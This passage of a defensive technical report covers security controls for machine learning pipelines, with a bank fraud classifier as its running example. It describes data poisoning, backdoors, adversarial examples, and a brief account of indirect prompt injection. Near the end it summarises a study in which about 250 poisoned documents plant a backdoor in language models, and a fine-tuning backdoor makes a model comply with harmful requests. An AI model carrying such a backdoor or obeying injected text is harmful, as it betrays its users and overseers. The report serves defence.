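# MLSecOps: Security Controls for Machine Learning in the Software Development Pipeline

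## Application security and what a trained model adds to it

MLSecOps is the practice of building security checks into every stage of designing, training, releasing and running a machine learning model. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. MLSecOps combines the older practices of DevSecOps, which builds security checks into the automated development and delivery of ordinary software, and MLOps, which covers the methods and tools for building, deploying, monitoring and retraining models.

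Both descend from DevOps, which *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces to Patrick Debois and the Agile Conference of 2008. Developers at the time wanted frequent updates, while the operators who ran the software wanted stability, and DevOps had both groups work on one automated process. Releases became much faster, but security did not keep up. *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is open for comment until 9 November, describes security in that period as an afterthought that teams added at the end. DevSecOps moved security checks towards the start of the project, which engineers call shifting left. The main argument for doing this, given in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), is that the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort it generally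 needs to reach the same level of security.

### The conventional workflow

NIST divides the software life cycle into seven phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate. To move from one phase to the next, a change must pass a control gate, a check that is automated where possible. The findings go back to the people planning the next round of work.

Threat modelling is part of the planning phase. The team starts from a description of the application and its architecture, works out who might attack it and how, and then lists the threats and security requirements. In NIST's model, the requirements go into a shared ticketing system as tasks, so that developers, operators and security staff can all see them.

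Code review and static analysis come next, while developers are writing code. A colleague reviews the source code, and a static analysis tool searches it, without running it, for dangerous patterns such as a database query that includes whatever text a user typed. Both methods produce a list of suspected flaws, usually with the file and line of each.

Dependency scanning checks the outside libraries that an application uses for known vulnerabilities. Most applications now consist largely of code that other people wrote, and developers often know little about how those people maintain it. NIST also recommends pinning each dependency to a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes.

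A signed build turns source code and configuration into an installable package, with a digital signature and a provenance record of where the package came from and how the build system made it. Systems later in the pipeline check the signature before they accept the package.

In dynamic testing, testers run the application and list the ways it misbehaves. They attack it as an outsider would, or feed it large numbers of malformed inputs (fuzzing), often in a temporary environment that the pipeline builds for the test and then destroys.

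Monitoring turns logs and measurements from the live system into alerts and evidence. Patching starts from a reported vulnerability and ends in corrected code, which passes through all the same gates as the original. Booth and colleagues also ask the producer to look for the root cause, so that the same type of flaw does not recur. They define vulnerability broadly to include coding bugs, insecure settings, mistaken assumptions about whom to trust, and outdated risk analyses.

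The workflow depends on most flaws having a specific location, an assumption so ordinary that security staff seldom mention it. Someone can find the faulty line or setting, change it, and rerun the existing tests to confirm that everything else still works.

### The machine learning lifecycle

A bank that wants to stop payments made with stolen cards can train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on several years of past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. The classifier gives each new payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold.

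In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, which divides such a project into nine stages. It builds on a reference architecture from the telecoms company Ericsson. The stages appear here as they would apply to the bank.

1. Planning and design: the bank settles what the classifier is for, models the threats to it and selects tools and controls.
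2. Data engineering: engineers collect, clean and prepare the past payments and keep track of their sources.
3. Experimentation: data scientists try different algorithms and settings and compare the results.
4. ML pipeline development and testing: engineers turn the best experiment into an automated sequence of training and testing steps that they can run again at will.
5. Continuous integration: every change to the code, the model or the pipeline sets off automated tests before it joins the shared version.
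6. Continuous delivery or deployment: automated workflows package the model and move it into the payment system.
7. Continuous training: the pipeline retrains the classifier on newer payments, validates the result and redeploys it.
8. Model serving: the deployed classifier receives live payments and returns scores, a step that engineers call inference.
9. Monitoring: staff watch for falling accuracy and for changes in the data, and respond by retraining or by restoring an earlier version.

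OpenSSF draws these stages as a loop and notes that in practice many of them run in parallel. The boundaries between stages are a matter of convenience, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) divides the same process into four.

Continuous training has no real counterpart in ordinary software. The bank needs it because customers and criminals both change their habits, so a classifier trained on payments from two years ago slowly becomes less accurate, which is called drift. Drift can also be sudden. *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (May 2020), a post from the IT services company NTT DATA, says that many models had lost accuracy during the Covid pandemic because the data reaching them had changed. When monitoring detects a drop in accuracy, or when enough new payments have accumulated, the bank's pipeline automatically collects the recent records, trains a new version, tests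 it on records held back from training and, if it scores well enough, deploys it.

Retraining can change the classifier's behaviour without any change to the code, and some of the training data comes from outsiders, including fraudsters. OpenSSF warns that frequent retraining leaves little room for people to review each version by hand, and that an attacker can spoil a little data in each cycle. A feedback problem can also arise without an attacker, because some of the new training data results from the model's own earlier decisions. If the classifier blocks a payment, for instance, the bank may never learn whether that payment was honest.

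OpenSSF wrote mainly about classical models such as the fraud classifier. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the term MLOps to also cover large language models, which generate text, and agents built on them. The same stages apply, but with different emphasis. A bank building a customer service assistant would probably adapt a model that another company had trained, so the model's origin would be a bigger concern than it is for the fraud classifier. The bank would also have to keep versions of its prompts, the written instructions given to the model, and it would retrain less often.

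MLSecOps adds security to this cycle. The origin of the name is a little uncertain. Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), a post from an AI security company, credits the security specialist Eugene Neelou with coining it in 2017. Neelou (2022) makes the same claim in *Introducing MLSecOps*, the slides of a conference talk. Adversa AI's *MLSecOps* (2022), a notice from the company he co-founded, dates the talk to 1 December 2022. The post and the slides are hardly independent sources, since the post's writer calls Neelou a colleague and had organised a competition with him, and neither provides a document from 2017. The word was in print by 22 May 2020, when the author at NTT DATA used it and wrote of introducing it.

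Academics often call MLSecOps "SecMLOps". For *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) searched research literature and practitioners' articles on the subject and kept only 13 items, 12 of them from practitioners. They found no widely accepted definition. The one academic source, by Zhang and Jaskolka, defined SecMLOps as "the explicit consideration and integration of security within the whole MLOps life cycle", and the practitioners defined MLSecOps in much the same way.

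### Attacks on a trained model

Neelou sorts attacks on models into infection, manipulation and exfiltration. The six attacks that matter most in the rest of the subject fit these categories fairly well.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. A fraud ring could open accounts at the bank, make many small payments in a distinctive pattern and never dispute them, so that the pattern enters the next training set labelled as legitimate. An insider could do this faster by changing the labels directly, which the Cloud Security Alliance lists separately as label flipping. The Alliance also distinguishes poisoning from data pollution, in which bad records enter the data by accident. Both may cause the same damage, and the bank may not be able to tell which one occurred.

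A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The fraud classifier might perform normally on ordinary payments but approve any payment whose reference field ends in a certain string. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, altering the weights of a finished model, or publishing a tampered model for others to build on.

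An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attack, also called evasion or input manipulation, doesn't change the model itself. For example, a thief with a stolen card might change the amount, hour and merchant of a purchase until the fraud score drops below the bank's threshold. Robust Intelligence describes two people in China who used this technique to defeat a facial recognition check in 2018, got into a municipal tax system and collected $77 million through false invoices.

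The remaining three attacks extract information from the model. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data, or of a person in it, from the model's outputs or weights. Someone who knows most of a customer's record at the bank, but not her usual monthly spending, could try many values for the missing figure and keep the one that best fits the scores the model returns.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. An outsider submits a payment he already knows about, notices that the classifier is unusually confident about it, and concludes that the bank trained on it. If the training set consisted of disputed payments, for example, he has learned that the customer was involved in a dispute.

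Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. A fraudster sends the classifier thousands of payments, records the scores and trains his own version. He can then test adversarial examples on it without the bank noticing. OpenSSF classes this as model theft, which also includes copying the model file from a poorly protected server. OpenSSF also maps each kind of attack to the lifecycle stages where it can occur, and threat modelling starts from this mapping.

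### How a trained model differs from code

Like other software, a fraud classifier relies on servers, libraries, passwords and configuration files. Conventional security checks apply to all of these, but they were not designed to examine the trained model.

That part is the weights. In one of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, the score for a payment is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

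Each x is a fact about the payment, such as its amount or its distance from the customer's home, each w is the weight that training has given to that fact, and b is a constant that training also sets. The source code for this takes a few lines, which are the same whether the classifier is excellent or has a backdoor in it, so reviewing them does not show which payments will pass. With twenty weights, an analyst could read the numbers and see that distance from home counts heavily towards fraud. A deep neural network may have millions of weights that act together, and a single weight rarely corresponds to a rule that a person could state. OpenSSF concludes that security teams have to rely on indirect methods, such as testing with hostile inputs, and considers current tools for explaining a model's decisions too limited to reveal hidden backdoors reliably. In the code that surrounds the model,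 static analysers may flag a risky function call in a training script but will not detect that the script that evaluates the model is inadequate.

Data, meanwhile, does part of the work that code does in other software. A common way to train the classifier above is to go through the records and, for each one, change every weight by the amount

−η(p − y)x,

where y is the record's label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), x is the fact that goes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that a payment scores 0.9 and its label says legitimate. The difference p − y is then 0.9, and training lowers every weight attached to a positive fact about that payment, so that similar payments score lower from then on. Whoever supplied the record, or its label, has made a small edit to the program without any access to the code.

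An attacker can degrade a model without altering any training records. OpenSSF gives the example of a configuration file that sets a pipeline to draw half of its training data from each of two sources, one less carefully curated than the other. If an attacker changes the split to 70/30 in favour of the worse source, the resulting model is worse. The usual validation may not detect the change, because every record is still genuine and has already passed its checks.

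Trained models also differ from conventional code in what counts as a failure. A conventional bug is a mistake in the code, and once a developer has fixed it, the input that used to trigger it generally becomes harmless. A classifier gets some share of its inputs wrong even when it works as intended. A bank might be content with a version that misses 2 per cent of fraudulent payments, and that could be a good result against fraudsters who each try once. But if one fraudster can submit a hundred variations of the same payment, and we assume for simplicity that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because attackers learn from refusals, or far lower, if the bank freezes the card after the third attempt. OpenSSF makes the same general point that many defences for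 machine learning only shift the odds, which is weak protection against an adversary with many attempts. A test before release can show that the error rate is below a limit on a particular set of inputs, but an attacker is free to choose inputs from outside that set.

Retraining a model seldom reproduces the same weights. With some care, a software team can build the same source code twice and get identical files, which lets an outsider confirm that a package came from its claimed source. Model training, by contrast, usually starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, and parallel hardware can round sums slightly differently from one run to the next. Libraries also change between runs. OpenSSF therefore expects that teams will often have to settle for testing whether a retrained model behaves much like the first, which limits what a provenance record can prove about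 a model file.

If the bank discovers that its classifier approves payments with a certain string in the reference field, there is no line of code to patch. Robust Intelligence, a vendor of testing products, claimed in 2023 that engineers had no tool for precisely correcting a model, could not force it to unlearn a backdoor, and could only hope to detect the problem. That claim is too absolute in practice. The bank can write an ordinary rule that rejects any payment containing the string, return to a version from before the attack if it kept one, or remove the suspect records and retrain the model. But the rule covers only the trigger that the bank knows about, the earlier version was not trained on the latest months of fraud patterns, and retraining produces a different model, whose behaviour on every other kind of payment the bank must recheck.

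## Threat modelling a machine learning system

Repairing a compromised model is slow and uncertain, so a team benefits from working out, before training begins, how someone might compromise it. The steps are the same as in threat modelling for an ordinary application, but each one covers different things because data can alter the program.

### The steps of a design review

Most teams start with a data flow diagram, which shows external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In an ordinary payment system, a payment enters through the customer's app, a process checks it and a database stores it. For a fraud classifier, the diagram must also show the stored payment entering a training set, an investigator labelling it, a training job using the payment and label to produce weights, and the new classifier classifying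 later payments. If the team uses a pretrained model, one that another organisation has already trained, the diagram needs an arrow from its supplier. It also needs an arrow for feedback, such as a dispute that arrives weeks after a payment and changes its label. The customer is therefore both a user and a supplier of training data.

Next, the team lists what each possible attacker can read, write or query. For the bank, the list might begin like this:

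- A fraudster with several accounts can write payments, and therefore training records. He can query the classifier by making a payment and seeing whether it goes through, but he cannot see the score.
- A merchant whose software receives the score itself learns more from each query.
- An investigator who handles disputes can write the labels on other people's payments.
- The supplier of a pretrained model can write weights.

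The amount of training data an attacker can corrupt matters as well as their permissions. Ten accounts that each make 20 payments a month add 2,400 records in a year, or 0.12 per cent of a training set of two million. A dishonest investigator could corrupt a much larger share.

The team then assigns threats to the elements of the diagram and writes a requirement for each threat it decides to address. In conventional software, a requirement can be absolute, such as that no customer may read another customer's balance. The bank cannot sensibly require that no training record be misleading, because it has no way to check. It can instead set limits, such as that no single source may supply more than a certain share of the training set, or that a new version of the model may not do worse than the old one on a trusted set of payments. The bank has to include these limits in the original design,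 because it cannot cap each source's share if it never recorded where its data came from.

Finally, the team chooses controls that meet the requirements. OpenSSF gives two examples of what can happen when a design omits them. If nobody plans to verify pretrained models, a backdoor in one can reach production, and without a planned limit on queries, an outsider can copy the model through its public interface. Tools help only partly at this stage. Threat Dragon, a free program for drawing data flows and recording threats, was not designed for machine learning, so the team must add the training sets and models itself.

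### STRIDE and the pedestrian detector

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft developed for conventional software. The name combines the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: an attacker pretends to be another person or system.
- Tampering: someone changes data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists.
- Information disclosure: data reaches people who should not see it.
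- Denial of service: an attacker makes the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains permissions that nobody meant to give them.

Each threat violates a security property. For example, spoofing violates authentication and tampering violates integrity. The team considers all six threats for every element in the diagram.

Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars. A pretrained vision-language model, which links images to words, generates rough labels for the parts of a scene, and the detector uses them in learning to tell pedestrians from their surroundings. Their data flow diagram has 16 elements: two external entities (the source of the raw images and the supplier of the pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores.

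Several people shared the rating. A security engineer judged how likely each threat was from known attack patterns, the system's architect judged its impact, and the engineer responsible for the pipeline estimated the operational consequences. Sixteen elements and six threats make 96 likelihood ratings, of which 6 were high, 42 medium and 48 low. The high ratings were:

- spoofing and tampering at the source of the raw images
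- spoofing, tampering and denial of service on the data flow that brings those images into the system
- denial of service at the process that runs the deployed detector

Five of the six therefore concern the arrival of images. The supplier of pretrained models received only medium ratings for spoofing and tampering, although a backdoor in its model could affect everything downstream. The paper does not justify individual ratings, but the team may have reasoned that it would download such a model once and could examine it, whereas images keep arriving. The ratings are one team's judgements about one system, and another team might rank the same threats differently.

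Label poisoning is an example of how a risk rating leads to a control. An attacker who can influence the incoming data could add false pedestrian labels, for example by moving the marked centre of a pedestrian onto a tree or streetlight. Zhang and colleagues rate this as a high risk for the incoming data flow and warn that poisoning even 5 to 10 per cent of the data can significantly degrade the detector. A labelling contractor could easily poison that much, whereas the fraudster with ten accounts would fall far short.

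The threat falls under their security goal of integrity, which has two requirements. Data must stay accurate and consistent through every processing stage, and the model must become less susceptible to manipulation. The first of three controls, input validation, detects and rejects unusual records. The second uses checksums and digital signatures to reveal changes made in transit. The third, adversarial training, adds deliberately altered inputs to the training set and mainly addresses attacks on the finished detector. The accompanying security policy also calls for a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples. If new data deviates too far from it, the pipeline quarantines the data until a data engineer and a security engineer have reviewed it.

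Only some of these measures would stop a false label. A checksum proves only that a label has not changed since someone computed the checksum, so a label that was false from the start passes. Input validation may catch a crude forgery, and the golden dataset gives reviewers something reliable to compare labels with. The requirement is too vague to test because it doesn't define how accurate the data must be or how to measure accuracy. The researchers' later experiment also follows the design only loosely. They count two training techniques, mixing patches from different images and stopping training early, as input validation, although neither checks any records.

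### Where STRIDE fits poorly

None of the six categories clearly applies if the false labels come from a company that the car manufacturer pays to label images. The company logs in under its own name and has permission to write labels. Its files arrive unaltered, and the logs correctly record who sent them. It gains no extra permissions and sees no secret data, and the service stays up.

A reviewer could define tampering broadly enough to cover any deliberate corruption of the model, as Zhang and colleagues more or less do. But each category also suggests remedies, and the usual ones for tampering are access rules, checksums and signatures, all of which the dishonest contractor satisfies. Slow poisoning of a continuously retrained model can also go unnoticed. In an OpenSSF example, the poisoned samples pass the security checks and the resulting drift triggers no alert.

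Adversarial examples are a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues list them under spoofing of the image source. But if someone walks past the car in a coat whose pattern confuses the detector, the camera is genuine and its image is accurate. They also describe adversarial examples in the text as a high risk for the deployed detector, but their matrix rates tampering there as medium, and its only high rating is for denial of service. This may be a slip, or the team may not have found an obvious column for the attack.

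Information disclosure describes the result of a privacy attack but not the method. An outsider can infer that a record was in the training data just by reading answers the system was meant to give. Zhang and colleagues propose encryption and access controls to protect confidentiality, but these do not limit what a permitted user can infer from permitted answers. They later add a limit on the rate of queries in their security policy.

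A team using STRIDE also rates elements one at a time, but a poisoned record enters at one element and causes damage at another, possibly months later. The team has to trace that path in a separate step.

STRIDE is still useful for the ordinary software around a model, where many incidents begin. Its spoofing category covers missing authentication and stolen credentials. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning pipelines, cites the ShadowRay incident of 2023, in which weak authentication let intruders take over computing resources and steal data. It also cites IBM research on the machine learning platforms of Microsoft, Google and BigML, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data or take models.

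The simplest adjustment is probably to also ask, for every element, what harm an authorised person could do while using the system as designed. The labelling contractor could poison the data. Someone who can only send queries could use adversarial examples, extract the model or carry out the attacks on privacy.

### Catalogues of known attacks

To answer that question, a team needs to know which attacks exist. Three public catalogues supply this information at different levels of detail.

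The shortest is the Machine Learning Security Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. It is written for developers and security specialists, and covers the general security hygiene of machine learning work as well as deliberate attacks. The list is useful as a checklist and a set of shared names, but OWASP still marks it as a draft that changes frequently, and one copy is labelled "Draft release v0.3".

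OpenSSF mapped the 2023 version of the list to its nine lifecycle stages. All ten threats apply to planning and design, because a poor decision there can lead to any of them. The other stages are as follows:

- ML01, input manipulation (adversarial examples): model serving and monitoring.
- ML02, data poisoning: data engineering, pipeline development and testing, continuous training, and monitoring.
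- ML03, model inversion: model serving.
- ML04, membership inference: model serving.
- ML05, model theft: model serving.
- ML06, AI supply chain attacks, which use compromised libraries, tools, datasets or models: every stage except monitoring.
- ML07, transfer learning attacks, in which a flaw planted in a pretrained model survives further training by its new owner: experimentation.
- ML08, model skewing, which uses misleading data or feedback to shift a model over time: data engineering, continuous training, and monitoring.
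- ML09, output integrity attacks, which alter the model's answers or overload the service: model serving and monitoring.
- ML10, model poisoning, which corrupts the weights or the training process directly: experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous deployment of models, and continuous training where several parties contribute updates to a shared model.

The categories overlap considerably. The same bad records could count as data poisoning or model skewing, and a tampered pretrained model could belong under ML06, ML07 or ML10. A team should therefore not measure a stage's risk by counting its entries.

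Some scenarios behind the mapping are more informative than the labels, particularly those in which the attacker targets the security checks. At the testing stage, the attacker poisons the test data so that a bad model passes. During monitoring, the attacker sends statistically unusual but harmless inputs, which trigger so many alerts that staff begin to ignore them. The data flow diagram should therefore include the test data and the alert system.

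MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems run by a non-profit US research organisation, is much more detailed. It organises attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point) and technique (how they do it). It also contains mitigations and case studies, so a team can follow an attack from first access to final damage and look up where something similar has happened. *Towards Secure MLOps* uses ATLAS to assign attack techniques to the phases of a pipeline.

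ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page from a security vendor, gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released two months later, and mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. It attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and describes wider coverage of language models and of agents that act with little supervision. A threat model that uses ATLAS should record the version, since a review from the previous year may lack whole groups of attacks.

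ATLAS has so many entries that a team also needs a way to set priorities. It now labels each technique by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence for its use. A technique marked "feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. The team can filter by this label to address the attacks with better evidence first, although a filter based on past evidence will miss new attacks.

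The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, is becoming less clear. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, includes techniques that focus on AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Security staff at a bank that already uses ATT&CK may therefore first read about some AI attacks there.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for attacks and classifies them by the type of system, the lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities and access. Knowledge and capabilities are separate because two attackers with the same access can differ in what they know. An attacker who knows a model's weights can calculate an adversarial example directly, while one who doesn't has to experiment with queries.

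The taxonomy treats predictive systems, such as the fraud classifier, separately from generative ones, such as a customer service assistant. For generative systems, it adds misuse as a class of attacker goal. These systems are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the model follows as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker hides this text in a document or web page that the assistant will read, so they don't need to interact with the assistant directly.

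AI 100-2 also has terms for cases that STRIDE handles badly. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker contributes training examples but does not control their labels. The fraud ring that makes many small payments and lets the bank label them as legitimate comes close to this. Vassilev and colleagues also describe mitigations and their limits. Their guidance is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

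The March 2025 edition is still current. Vassilev and colleagues uploaded a corrected file that April, and a June 2025 notice reports an error on the page where the index of attack identifiers begins. A team should check the correction before copying those identifiers into its own records.

The catalogues do not include a team's own data flows or the likelihood of an attack on its system. A common method for applying them stage by stage is still being developed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Threat Model*, a draft that adapts DevSecOps threat modelling to each MLOps stage, was open for review until 17 April 2026.

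### From threats to controls

The stage where an attack happens is often a poor place to stop it. OpenSSF maps membership inference to model serving, but one of the main defences, differential privacy, is applied during training. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. The table below therefore gives the stage where each added control runs. These controls come mainly from OpenSSF and Zhang and colleagues, and they supplement conventional controls, which are still necessary.

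| Attack class | Conventional control | Why it falls short | Added control | Stage where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access rules and checksums | An authorised supplier can send false records with valid checksums | Outlier checks, comparison with trusted data, records of each source | Data engineering; continuous training |
| Backdoor | Code review and functional tests | The code is clean, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears | Searches for poisoned records and hidden triggers | Experimentation; pipeline development and testing |
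| Tampered pretrained model | Dependency scanning | Scanners find known flaws in libraries but do not examine weights | Model signatures, provenance records and scans of model files | Experimentation; continuous integration; continuous deployment |
| Adversarial example | Checks on input format and range | The altered input is well formed | Adversarial training and tests with hostile inputs | Experimentation; pipeline development and testing |
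| Prompt injection | Filters for dangerous characters or commands | Ordinary sentences can act as instructions | Limits on what the assistant can do, filters on inputs and outputs | Planning and design; model serving |
| Model inversion | Encryption and access control | The attacker works from answers that he may see | Less detailed outputs, limits on queries | Model serving |
| Membership inference | Encryption and access control | Permitted answers can reveal who was in the training data | Differential privacy | Experimentation; continuous training |
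| Model extraction | Protection of the model file | The attacker can build a copy from ordinary queries | Limits on queries, less detailed outputs | Model serving |

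## Controlling what enters the training data

The first pipeline controls after the design review apply to training data. Prevention often works better than detection here, according to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) that was endorsed by agencies from seven other countries.

The bank's fraud classifier learns mainly from the bank's own payments. Suppose the bank also buys a monthly file of labelled payments from a data company, because its own payments include too few examples of some kinds of fraud. Each record in that file must pass several checks before it enters the training set.

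### From the supplier to the training set

The bank first decides whether to accept data from this company. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, advises organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to consider demanding a formal certificate that the data is free from known compromised material. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), a think tank report, gives similar advice under the slogan "Know Your Supplier". Companies already vet their software vendors, but a data supplier has to answer different questions, such as where it got the records, who labelled them and whether outsiders can add to them. Vetting catches suppliers who have no good answers, but it misses an honest supplier who has been deceived. The certificate has the same weakness, because a company that never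 looked for bad data can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

The bank can give each source a trust level rather than simply approve or reject it. The level determines how closely the bank checks the source's records, how long it holds them before use, and how much of the training set they may fill. Frauds that its own investigators have confirmed might get the highest level, the purchased file a middle one, and payments from accounts opened last month the lowest. The bank must keep the level attached to each record and protect the configuration file that sets the mixture of sources.

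When the file arrives, it goes into quarantine, a storage area cut off from the bank's other systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends scanning it there automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and moving it only after it has passed a basic level of checks. A list of changes to the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the agencies added this advice in March 2026. Quarantine works well against malware. A false label doesn't damage the computer that stores it, so quarantine helps against poisoning mainly by giving the other checks time to run.

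The bank then computes a cryptographic hash of the file, signs it and stores the file as the first version. NSA recommends that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version, and that lasting changes be added as new entries with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the pipeline verifies the signed database. If the check fails, the run stops and staff audit the whole database. These measures detect tampering with stored records by an intruder or employee, even if only one label is altered. Like the checksums on the pedestrian labels, though, a hash cannot show that the data was accurate in the first place, so a file that arrived with 500 false labels will still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns of this limitation.

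A schema check then compares each record with a written description of a valid one, much like input validation in ordinary software. For example, the amount must be a positive number, the currency must exist, and the label must be 0 or 1. The check catches broken exports, missing fields and clumsy forgeries, but a careful attacker can easily pass it.

A distribution check compares the whole batch with earlier ones, using figures such as the average amount or the proportion of payments labelled as fraud. NSA gives the example of a data field that changes from miles to kilometres. Every value would still be a valid number, so a schema check might pass it, but the typical distance would jump by about 60 per cent. Small additions are much harder to detect. The fraud ring's ten accounts, each making 20 payments a month, add 200 records to the roughly 167,000 that the bank collects monthly. If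 12 per cent of payments are normally below 5 dollars and all of the ring's are, the share of payments below 5 dollars rises to 12.1 per cent. Chance alone could move it that far, and holidays and inflation can also shift it.

Outlier detection examines records one at a time and flags those that differ greatly from the rest. A simple version measures how far each value is from the average. A better one considers combinations of values, such as the account holder's age, the item bought and the time of day. NSA recommends using such methods to remove suspicious records before training, but provides no measurements of how well they work. Real fraud is unusual too, so a bank that discards the strangest 1 per cent of its payments may lose many of the examples that its fraud classifier most needs. It would do better to have a person review them. The fraud ring can also avoid detection by choosing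 payments that look ordinary individually and are suspicious only as a group. A search for near-duplicates might find these payments, though NSA recommends such searches because repeated records can accidentally distort a model.

In a label audit, a second person relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. Suppose the bank rechecks 500 of 20,000 purchased labels. If the supplier has falsified 5 per cent of the labels, the auditor should find about 25 false ones. If it has falsified only 24, the chance that the sample contains even one is a little under half, and the auditor may mistake that one for an honest error. Auditing each labeller separately makes a dishonest one easier to identify. Label audits can't detect the fraud ring's small payments, because those really are undisputed and the auditor would also label them as legitimate.

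Finally, the pipeline writes a lineage record, which lists the data's source and hash, the checks it passed, every transformation and the models trained on it. The record helps the bank trace bad data later, though it doesn't block it. Suppose the bank learns after eight months that an employee of the data company had been selling false labels. It can use the record to find the models trained on that company's data, rather than having to suspect every model it has trained since the contract began. The NSA recommends a signed ledger to which people can only add entries, so that no one can secretly rewrite the history. It concedes that organisations may also need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with such a ledger.

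OpenSSF suggests using GUAC, a free tool that maps how software components and datasets depend on one another. Staff can use it to trace a bad prediction back to a dataset, or to find which models need retraining after a source turns out to be malicious. Tracing a prediction to a single record is much harder, because every training record affects the same weights.

Most of this guidance covers what an organisation should do but not how strict each check should be. NIST is developing more detailed guidelines that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including training and test data.

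### How few documents are enough

The design review suggested capping the share of training data that any one source may supply. Such a cap assumes that an attacker needs to control a certain proportion of the data, which seems wrong for large language models.

Such a model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

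The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights), on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

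Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for it, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

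With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model trained on the standard amount, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

In two smaller experiments, a backdoor's success also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the first, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The result held whether poisoned examples made up 0.1 per cent of the data or 5 per cent. The second experiment tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers train an existing model for a particular purpose. This backdoor was more dangerous because it made the model comply with harmful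 requests that it would otherwise refuse. The result held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The pretraining result is limited to gibberish output, a nuisance the team chose partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining. They did not show that 250 web documents could make a model give dangerous advice or write insecure code. They tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, where an attacker would need access to a much more closely guarded dataset. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters.

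Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers carry out before release, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. The 2024 experiment from which they took the gibberish attack suggested that such backdoors do survive, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on less text than usual. Hubinger and others found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted them during pretraining. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

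Even with these limits, the result is bad news for manual review. Assume that an average document has 1,000 tokens, so that 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. Reviewers who read a random 0.01 per cent of these would have to read 26,000. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the 250 poisoned documents is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025,

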